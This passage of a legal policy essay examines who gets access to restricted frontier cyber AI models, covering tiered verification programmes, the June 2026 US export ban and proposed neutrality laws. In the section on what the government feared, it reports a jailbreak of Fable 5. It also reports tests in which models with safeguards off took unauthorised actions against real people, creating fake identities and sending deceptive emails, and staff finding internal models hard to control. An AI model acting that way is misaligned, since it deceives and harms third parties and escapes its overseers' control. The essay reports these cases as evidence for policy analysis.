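According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, but at the end of April it restricted its own cyber model to verified defenders. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products and access tiers. Three of Daybreak's launch partners were already in Glasswing, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, so some companies had access to both leading models while others were still asking for access to one.

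Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and gives organisations specialised cyber models. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, about ten times Glasswing's membership in June, though the figure includes those approved for only the lower tier.

The lower tier has also become less useful. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its older models for Blue users, but by late November Blue users had the same safeguards as the public on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Only Red users get the relaxed version of those models, and they need a separate approval to use the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. A regulator that counted only approved customers would miss this change, because Blue customers keep their status even as the best capability is limited to others.

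Red customers can't count on keeping a particular model either. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, about nine months after announcing it, and tells customers to move to the best cyber model available to them. Most will probably be better off with a newer model, but a bank that has built its security checks around the old one has no right to keep using it and no guarantee of qualifying for its successor.

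OpenAI's subsidies are larger than Anthropic's. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water companies, small banks and local governments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants customers to use it up within six months. A week later, in an announcement about the US government, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Blue at half price, while Red would stay at the standard price.

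Utility law would allow some of these differences. A rural water company has less money than a large bank, which is a relevant reason for a discount. Differences based on nationality are harder to defend on that ground, because a small water company in Portugal is no richer than one in Ohio. OpenAI started with the United States, but said it intended to include partner countries within weeks.

OpenAI also reaches customers through security firms and consultancies, including Accenture, IBM and the French company Capgemini. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the approved firm does the work for its clients without giving them access to the models. This helps a bank that can't get approval itself. It puts a small security firm outside the programme at a disadvantage, because its clients can now hire a competitor with a better tool.

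### Europe asks for equal terms

On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British banks would get Mythos within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). Three months later the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks still had no date for access. White may well have meant what she said, since the US administration opposed wider access and that could explain the delay. But a bank that had planned its security work around her statement would have had no remedy.

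Regulators and policymakers had already issued a series of warnings about Mythos and banks' old computer systems at the International Monetary Fund's spring meeting in Washington, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). By May, large American banks with early access were racing to fix dozens of weaknesses the model had found. In July, the euro area's banks still didn't have Mythos. That month the European Central Bank's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, wrote to bank chief executives telling them to protect their internet-facing systems first, according to a report carried by Euronext.

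So the delay gave American banks a head start on repairs. This put other banks at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that any European bank suffered a break-in because of the delay.

The European Commission also asked for access. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting it. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to go to San Francisco at the end of the month to ask again. A government that has to send officials to a company's head office to ask for a product is close to the supplicant that Pettit worries about.

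Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a member of the European Parliament's liberal group, told Schaefer that the EU must have Mythos "on equal terms". Sandro Gozi, from the same group, also wanted access but thought Europe couldn't depend on private companies, or on decisions taken elsewhere, to understand its own weaknesses. An enforceable duty to serve would give Yon-Courtin most of what she asked for, but it wouldn't satisfy Gozi, because the company and the decisions would still be foreign.

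Europe's own developers couldn't fill the gap. The French company Mistral was the obvious candidate, but Schaefer describes it as far behind the American firms in technology and capital. The practical alternative was OpenAI, another American company. Retail Banker International reported that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, and that NatWest and Santander already had it under existing arrangements. DIGIT reported that the offer extended to financial organisations in the EU, Japan and Canada. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced models, was also to get access.

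George Osborne, the former British finance minister who handles OpenAI's relations with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". He also said that the tools had to be "in the hands of the right people", and OpenAI decided who those people were.

OpenAI's generosity is weak evidence about how a sole holder would behave. OpenAI had a chance to win over a rival's most attractive potential customers, who couldn't buy from that rival. If OpenAI had been the only company with such a model, it could have let the banks wait.

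The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually gained access. The Financial Times had listed it and NATO among the organisations receiving access in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), but the American order that month intervened. On 10 September, five months after Glasswing launched, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models.

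The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to applicants for Mythos. Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access, the lowest tier, within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though in late 2026 high demand was slowing those reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Anthropic set the starting price of Mythos 5.2 at 68% below what Glasswing's members were to pay for Mythos Preview after their free credits ran out. No regulator required the cut. A European bank admitted in November could use a better model than JPMorgan had in the spring, but it had missed the free credits and the months of early warning.

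Anthropic also said that Glasswing's existing members would move to the highest tier. JPMorgan therefore reached that tier through its membership. A European bank that wasn't a member has to show that Red Team Access isn't enough for its work before it can pass the joint review with the US government. Early members had already passed security checks, which may justify a quicker process. But their advantage began with a choice that Anthropic never fully explained, and it continued after the shortage of places ended.

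Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds and a British government adviser on AI in banking, suggested designating AI companies as "critical" suppliers to the finance sector. This would put them under financial regulators, as it already has with four American cloud companies (Seers). Regulators could then ask how reliable the service was, but the designation wouldn't by itself oblige a company to serve a bank it had turned away.

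### Researchers and refused requests

Companies choose outside evaluators partly by reputation. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be trying to admit only the best testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was still an unknown. Reputation is a poor basis for choosing who checks a company's claims, though it's a sensible one for choosing a consultant. A new public body can't build a record without models to test, and OpenAI's offer gave the AI Office a way to start building one.

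Security researchers' ordinary work looks like an attack. In an example from OpenAI, the standard GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, software that runs many websites, and offers to help detect the flaw instead. For a verified user, the same model builds a deliberately vulnerable server and the code to break into it, which a researcher needs to demonstrate the flaw. Anthropic's Fable 5 initially passed some cybersecurity and biology questions to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, acknowledged to Axios that those questions would include some legitimate security work.

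For individuals who qualify, verification can be quick. A writer for AppSec Santa had a request blocked in the morning and was approved by Anthropic by the afternoon, though this is one person's experience of the early programme. Anthropic warns verified users that the safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

Even a skilled expert can't apply alone for the upper tier of access at Anthropic or OpenAI. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and produce a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. OpenAI says some individuals have Daybreak Red "as an exception", but nobody can apply for one. A good researcher unknown to OpenAI has no way to find out why it made these exceptions. Railways drew the same complaint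 when they gave secret rebates to favoured shippers.

Biologists apply to Anthropic through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which it announced alongside Mythos 5.1, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Separating it from the cyber programme is reasonable, since a bank's security team has no need to design proteins, but a nondiscrimination rule would then need a different test for each field. A certificate in penetration testing is some evidence that a person attacks computers lawfully for a living. It's less clear what document would show that a virologist is safe to serve, and a mistake there could do much more harm.

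### Measured against a carrier's duties

| Duty | Glasswing, from April | Cyber Verification Program, from October | Daybreak, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | General: critical software, then scale of harm | Detailed evidence for each tier | Broad factors |
| Equal terms | Anthropic picked members | Same rules for new applicants, but early members start at the top | Discounts by type of customer; individual exceptions |
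| Reasons for refusal | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Outside appeal | None | None; can reapply after seven days | None; support staff look at mistaken blocks |
| Reviewed price | No | No | No |

Anthropic has made a lot of progress on the first row. Its October criteria are specific enough for a testing firm to know in advance which documents it needs. OpenAI's are vaguer. One factor is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which a company could use to justify almost any decision. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, so it can refuse a paying customer whether or not that customer is dangerous.

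Anthropic took six months to move from a chosen list to an open application for Mythos. This progress gives some support to the view that companies can manage access without a law. But AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail in cyber skills by about four to seven months, so Anthropic published proper criteria at about the time others could be expected to catch up. A duty to serve would have been most useful between April and October, when outsiders had no rules to apply under.

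Anthropic's own products complicate the second row. Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August. Anthropic said the same day that the model was "coming soon" to its security partners' tools. By October other firms could apply to build similar products, so Anthropic's head start may have been short. Anthropic could argue that it needed to try the safeguards on its own product first. A regulator would want to check that claim, because Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be first.

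There's a smaller inequality in privacy terms. Mythos users normally have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Eligible customers who already had a zero-retention agreement can keep it, while others have to wait for a new system that monitors data stored on the customer's side. A bank may care more about this than about price.

None of these complaints shows that either company unfairly rejected a particular applicant. Outsiders can't tell whether either did, because nobody independent sees the refusals. Anthropic named its eleven launch partners but not the other 40 or the 150 it added in June. Members' fear of attackers is a decent reason not to publish the list, but it doesn't justify withholding the list or the refusals from a regulator.

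### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also decide to serve nobody. Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

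An access duty rests on the assumption that the danger comes mainly from customers, whom an eligibility test can screen. If the model itself is hard to control, checking a bank's registration number and its testers' certificates does not reduce the main risk. A regulator that ordered the company to serve qualified customers anyway would make things worse. Similarly, a railway must carry properly packed chlorine but can reject a leaking tank car.

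That would give a company an easy excuse to refuse access, because outsiders can't inspect a model they have never used. The company could also use the model for its own research while telling everyone else it was too dangerous. A regulator would at least have to test the model and ask whether the company had stopped using it for the work it refused to do for others.

Outsiders can get some benefit from a model they never use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, reported them, and waited for repairs before publishing the details. A duty to do that kind of work for the public would be much safer than a duty to give customers access. This approach works best for open-source software, which anybody can read. A bank that wanted the same help with its private systems would have to show its code to the company, and a foreign defence ministry would almost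 certainly refuse to do so.

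## Evidence from AI in use: governments overriding access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected users. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. By that night nobody, including Americans, could use them, and Fable 5 remained unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic wanted to serve these customers but the US government wouldn't let it, and an access duty on the company doesn't obviously solve that problem.

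### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The agencies had to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sending it to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

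The order gave officials no power to require a licence or advance permission for a new model. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that the government had no veto over launches. It also warned that voluntary terms might later appear in procurement rules and contracts.

Part of the order resembles utility policy. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But its final section rules out any right enforceable against the government, so a community bank that never got this help couldn't sue over it.

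### The ban on foreign users

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

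Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular AI model. The law firm advised companies to check whether their sales platforms, coding tools or automated agents were sending requests to Fable in the background. Some companies may have depended on the model without realising it.

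The ban also cut off people whose access a safety regulator would normally want to preserve. Britain's AISI lost access while still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

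### What the government feared

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found one for Fable 5. Rozenshtein relays the government's side from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration then turned reluctantly to export controls as a last resort. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon.

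Anthropic, by contrast, said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

The government's fear had some basis. Repairing software flaws takes much the same skill as exploiting them, so an innocent-sounding request is little evidence of a harmless purpose. Fable was open to the general public, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Tests in July also showed what Fable's underlying model, Mythos 5, could do. AISI gave it and an OpenAI model internet access and turned off key safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against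 real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. This danger came from the models themselves rather than from a criminal customer, but the tests make it harder to argue that officials had imagined the capability.

However, the order was poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Russia, but the order would have let every American keep Fable if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. American and British officials had reviewed the model before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

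Anthropic was already in a feud with the administration. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Security may not have been the only motive, though none of this proves there was another. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that Commerce may have had no tool except a private letter to one company because there were no broader safety rules for AI. The order sorted people by nationality because export law does.

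### The terms of the return

Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were about a hundred American organisations, which the government didn't name. The letter granting permission left the restrictions on Fable in place. Mythos 5 therefore came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes some sense because its users had been vetted and Fable's hadn't.

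OpenAI announced the same day that it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the US government had approved. The administration had asked for this without issuing a public order. OpenAI had been the British banks' alternative in the spring, but for a few weeks that summer, the US government was limiting access to the newest models from both companies. Both still sold older models, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, so the cut-off was far from complete.

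Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones; and
- report malicious activity.

Commerce could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short of its promises. The reported terms include promises from the company to the government but none from the government to customers. Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, an executive order had disclaimed any power to require approval.

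### Whether a prompt is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a specified kind of export. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic covered everyone in the world except American citizens and lawful residents.

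Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for denying a Canadian access. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is less clear whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though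 an expert can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's source code from it.

Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay still calls it a considerable stretch to treat an ordinary exchange with a model as a release.

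Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But this theory applies to particular answers, not to the whole models that the letter covered. He also noted that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law went that far.

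These doubts didn't help customers at the time. Anthropic disagreed with the order and obeyed it the same evening.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, did sue. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the ban would have hurt it even if Anthropic had managed to keep serving Americans. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction to stop enforcement during the case. It argued that a company can't regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension.

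War on the Rocks quotes Legion's claim that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion had good reason to challenge Commerce's authority, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary rules for reviewing government agencies. A customer generally has to show that Commerce had no power to issue the order or that the order violated the Constitution, not just that it was unreasonable.

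Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the claim. American judges usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, though Legion could argue that the dispute isn't over because Commerce says it may reimpose restrictions. Customers regained access to the models through talks between Anthropic and Commerce that didn't involve Legion.

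### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

Executive Order 14409 had also called for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute the repairs. The White House and three departments launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Banks without Mythos could benefit from those repairs.

That same week, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also control access to new models. Quartz's summary of the report described a central body whose approval companies would need before bringing partners into a launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* added that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approved releases, saying that companies took part voluntarily and that decisions about timing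 and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and later events only partly match its report. It's hard to imagine White House officials checking every name, given how many Daybreak users OpenAI had approved by the autumn and how quickly Anthropic was aiming to decide lower-tier applications. But Anthropic reviews each application for its highest tier with the US government, and OpenAI accepted a government-vetted list for GPT-5.6. Most likely, the government has a say over access to the newest models and the strongest capabilities and mostly leaves the rest to the companies.

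Since June, companies may also feel less free to refuse a voluntary request, because they remember what happened to Anthropic. For customers, an informal request can be worse than a formal power, because it leaves no official decision to challenge. If officials quietly keep a bank off a list, the bank may hear only that the company hasn't selected it.

### Rules that applicants can't read

The White House announced on 1 August that it had finished the framework for reviewing models before release. Three days later, officials went through it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

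Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, but one of her sources said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which even their own staff have limited use of it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, although they cannot be withdrawn once released. Some smaller developers disliked the exclusion because customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

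Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, wanted an agency that people could see and question. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text, the names of the participants, and the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. The group cited press reports that Trump took a close interest in companies' political donations. It worried that donations might affect which companies got favourable treatment, though it had no evidence of this.

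The government has a decent reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. If those conditions are secret too, a hospital can't prepare to meet them. If officials refuse it, the hospital can't tell whether they had a real concern about its security or preferred somebody else.

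### Plans for "sovereign AI"

Foreign politicians reacted to the June ban within days. They wanted "sovereign AI", meaning that their own countries, or Europe as a whole, should control the models, computers and data they depend on. Few asked for fairer terms. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected their responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

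The European Commission had published a plan on 3 June, nine days before the ban. One proposed law is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission was seeking about €422 billion of investment across the package over a decade, in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but hadn't settled how to finance it. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

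Other ideas were cheaper. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that Europe should try to match the American models. She preferred smaller models and alliances with like-minded countries.

None of this came close to creating a second holder of Mythos-level capabilities. The United States and China together have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI figure that Nolan cites. As with Galileo, the wish for independence came before the American conduct that strengthened it. It is hard to judge from a few days of angry statements how much the ban strengthened that wish.

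Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the ban should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the motive, since the order applied to every foreign country and also hurt Americans. But it doesn't answer Salla's complaint, which, like Pettit's, is about the power to cut people off, whatever the motive.

### If the hospitals had had a right to service

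If British hospitals had had all the rights of a railway's customers on 12 June, including published conditions, equal terms, reviewed prices and an independent appeal, Anthropic would have had to serve them only until 5:21 that afternoon. After that, serving them would have been illegal, and a common carrier doesn't have to break the law to serve a customer. The hospitals could have appealed, but the appeal would have found that Anthropic had treated them fairly and would not have restored their access.

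The effect of the duty would have depended on which country created it. If Britain had, Anthropic would have faced conflicting orders from the two governments. Britain could have fined the company, but the United States could have prosecuted its executives, so it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government. If Congress had created the duty, it could also have limited the export power, for instance by requiring Commerce to give reasons and undergo a quick independent review before cutting off existing users in allied countries. A reviewer might have settled within days how serious the Fable jailbreak was. But any sensible law would let the government skip that review in an emergency, and the government would have said this case was one.

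Keeping a copy of the model in Britain would help less than it seems, because American export law can still apply to a controlled item after it has left the country. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, his notice covered "reexport" and "in-country transfer" as well as exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic would therefore have had to switch off a British data centre too. The hospitals would have been safe only if Britain could run the model without the company's help, which would have made Britain almost a second holder.

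Foreign users also had an accidental protection in June because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans. The US government couldn't cut them off without angering American customers, one of which sued. Foreign users may not have that protection next time, because Anthropic now checks the identity of everyone who applies for Mythos. The checks make it safer to serve applicants, but would also make it much easier to drop the foreign ones and keep the rest.

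So a foreign user's assurance of access can be no better than a promise by the American government. Foreign buyers of reactor fuel had a written promise, but officials in Washington still decided who went without in 1974. Allied users have regained a good deal of access since the ban, but only by permission, and the Commerce Department has said it may restrict the models again.

For now, the US government's own interests may protect foreign users better than any promise. A long ban would have damaged confidence in American AI companies, as Rozenshtein noted, and the June ban ended in less than three weeks. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the ban, now warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it burdened its own companies with too many rules. That pressure exists because foreign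 customers can go elsewhere. If an American company were the only holder, the government could keep a ban in place for much longer before the company lost any business.

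## Proposed access duties for AI, tested against the evidence

Most proposals for access duties on AI aim to protect start-ups that build products on a large developer's models. Few deal with a model too dangerous to sell to everybody. The proposals that bind companies would not have stopped the US government from cutting off foreign users in June 2026. Still, the existing proposals contain several parts that a workable duty would need.

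### Utility tools for AI models

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, borrow several tools from the law of railways and telephones. One is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 generally stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. A similar rule would make Anthropic choose between supplying Mythos and selling Claude Security, so it could not favour its own scanner. Such a rule is easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

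But a separated company can still pick its customers, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out. Separation would not have helped a British bank that wanted the same model as JPMorgan. To address this, they would use nondiscrimination and equal-access rules, with published prices and sometimes rates set by a regulator. They think these rules could apply to AI models and to APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. The general principle is that a platform must serve all comers, with limited exceptions, and access to a restricted model would depend almost entirely on those exceptions.

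They consider such rules second-best when used alone, because a regulator has to monitor the company or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

The article supports access duties as a way to increase competition, so it doesn't support the other half of the bargain that a defender of exclusive control has in mind, which is a law that keeps competitors out. An earlier draft, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), had a section on entry restrictions and licensing, but the published article doesn't list them among its utility-law tools.

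Sitaraman adds in 2026 that utilities usually sell services, which customers can't trade among themselves. If a wholesaler refuses to sell laptops to a bank, the bank can buy them from another customer, but JPMorgan can't resell its Mythos access to HSBC. He also counts "functional" monopolies, where a company effectively has a monopoly over some customers because switching is expensive. A security firm that had built its tools around one model could be such a customer, even if OpenAI sold a similar model.

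Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that he sees intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water. OpenAI might itself be regulated, so his welcoming the label raises the question of what the company would gain. Some critics think utility law as a whole is a case of regulatory capture, in which businesses turn regulation to their own benefit. Sitaraman replies that some of the law's goals, such as reliable supply and faster investment, are supposed to help business. That is a fair answer to the general charge, but there is still a danger that a sole holder would help write the test its customers must pass, much as Comsat helped write the conditions for launching its competitors' satellites.

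### Windsurf and the AI neutrality law

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) comes closest to an enforceable rule because it includes sample text for an Act of Congress. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on one of Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025, Windsurf's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early May, news reports said the two companies had agreed to the deal.

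Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, linked the decision to OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. The sale to OpenAI then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

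The model law would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability, access and the versions they can use. The developer's own products would count as customers. A developer couldn't give its affiliates priority for scarce computing power, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app maker's confidential business information to compete with it. It would also have to publish its prices and policies on refusing service. The law would cover every company that offers a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt), so a customer wouldn't have to prove that the developer was dominant.

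Windsurf would probably have won under this text. Anthropic might have argued that a coding tool OpenAI was about to acquire wasn't in the same position as an independent one, since OpenAI could have used Claude's answers to train its own models. A court would have wanted evidence of that, and an explanation of why five days' notice was enough.

The text has a large gap, though, because it would let a developer withhold its best model from everyone or overcharge all customers equally. Ramzanali and Rajan modelled the main clause on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which bans discrimination, but included no equivalent of section 201, which requires telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request and charge reasonable prices. The law would therefore have helped Windsurf, an existing customer whose competitors kept their access, much more than it would help anyone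 who wants a model that the developer keeps to itself.

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed rule has a drafting problem in how it treats safety refusals. They say it should have exceptions for unlawful activity, AI work by adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Their sample text puts these exceptions in a list of things that the law does not require a developer to do. That works for hostile states, because the developer needn't serve an entity that a foreign adversary controls or that is on certain government lists. But for misuse, the clause read literally only frees a developer from having to protect against malicious activity or prevent security incidents. It doesn't state that the developer may refuse a customer in order to do so.

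A developer that turned away a suspicious applicant would have to argue from the general wording that the refusal was reasonable, or that the applicant wasn't similar to its other customers. It would probably win a clear case, but a law on dangerous models should state the right to refuse explicitly. One sentence would be enough, but without a published test for when it applies, it would excuse almost any refusal.

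A British bank could probably use the law, because the law takes its definition of "person" from an antitrust statute that includes foreign companies. But the law makes an exception for a developer's good-faith compliance with other laws, so the June export order would still have overridden it.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of enforcer to Congress, which could pick the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, and could also let states and private parties sue. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency. They argue that the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries, and that these workarounds build up like shortcuts in old software. Using export controls to deal with a jailbreak is a good example. A new agency would have the expertise, but if it supervised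 only one company, that company could easily capture it.

### Speech and property claims

An American developer would probably challenge an access duty under the First Amendment. It could argue that choosing who may use its model is like an editor choosing what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection and ordering of users' posts as protected expression.

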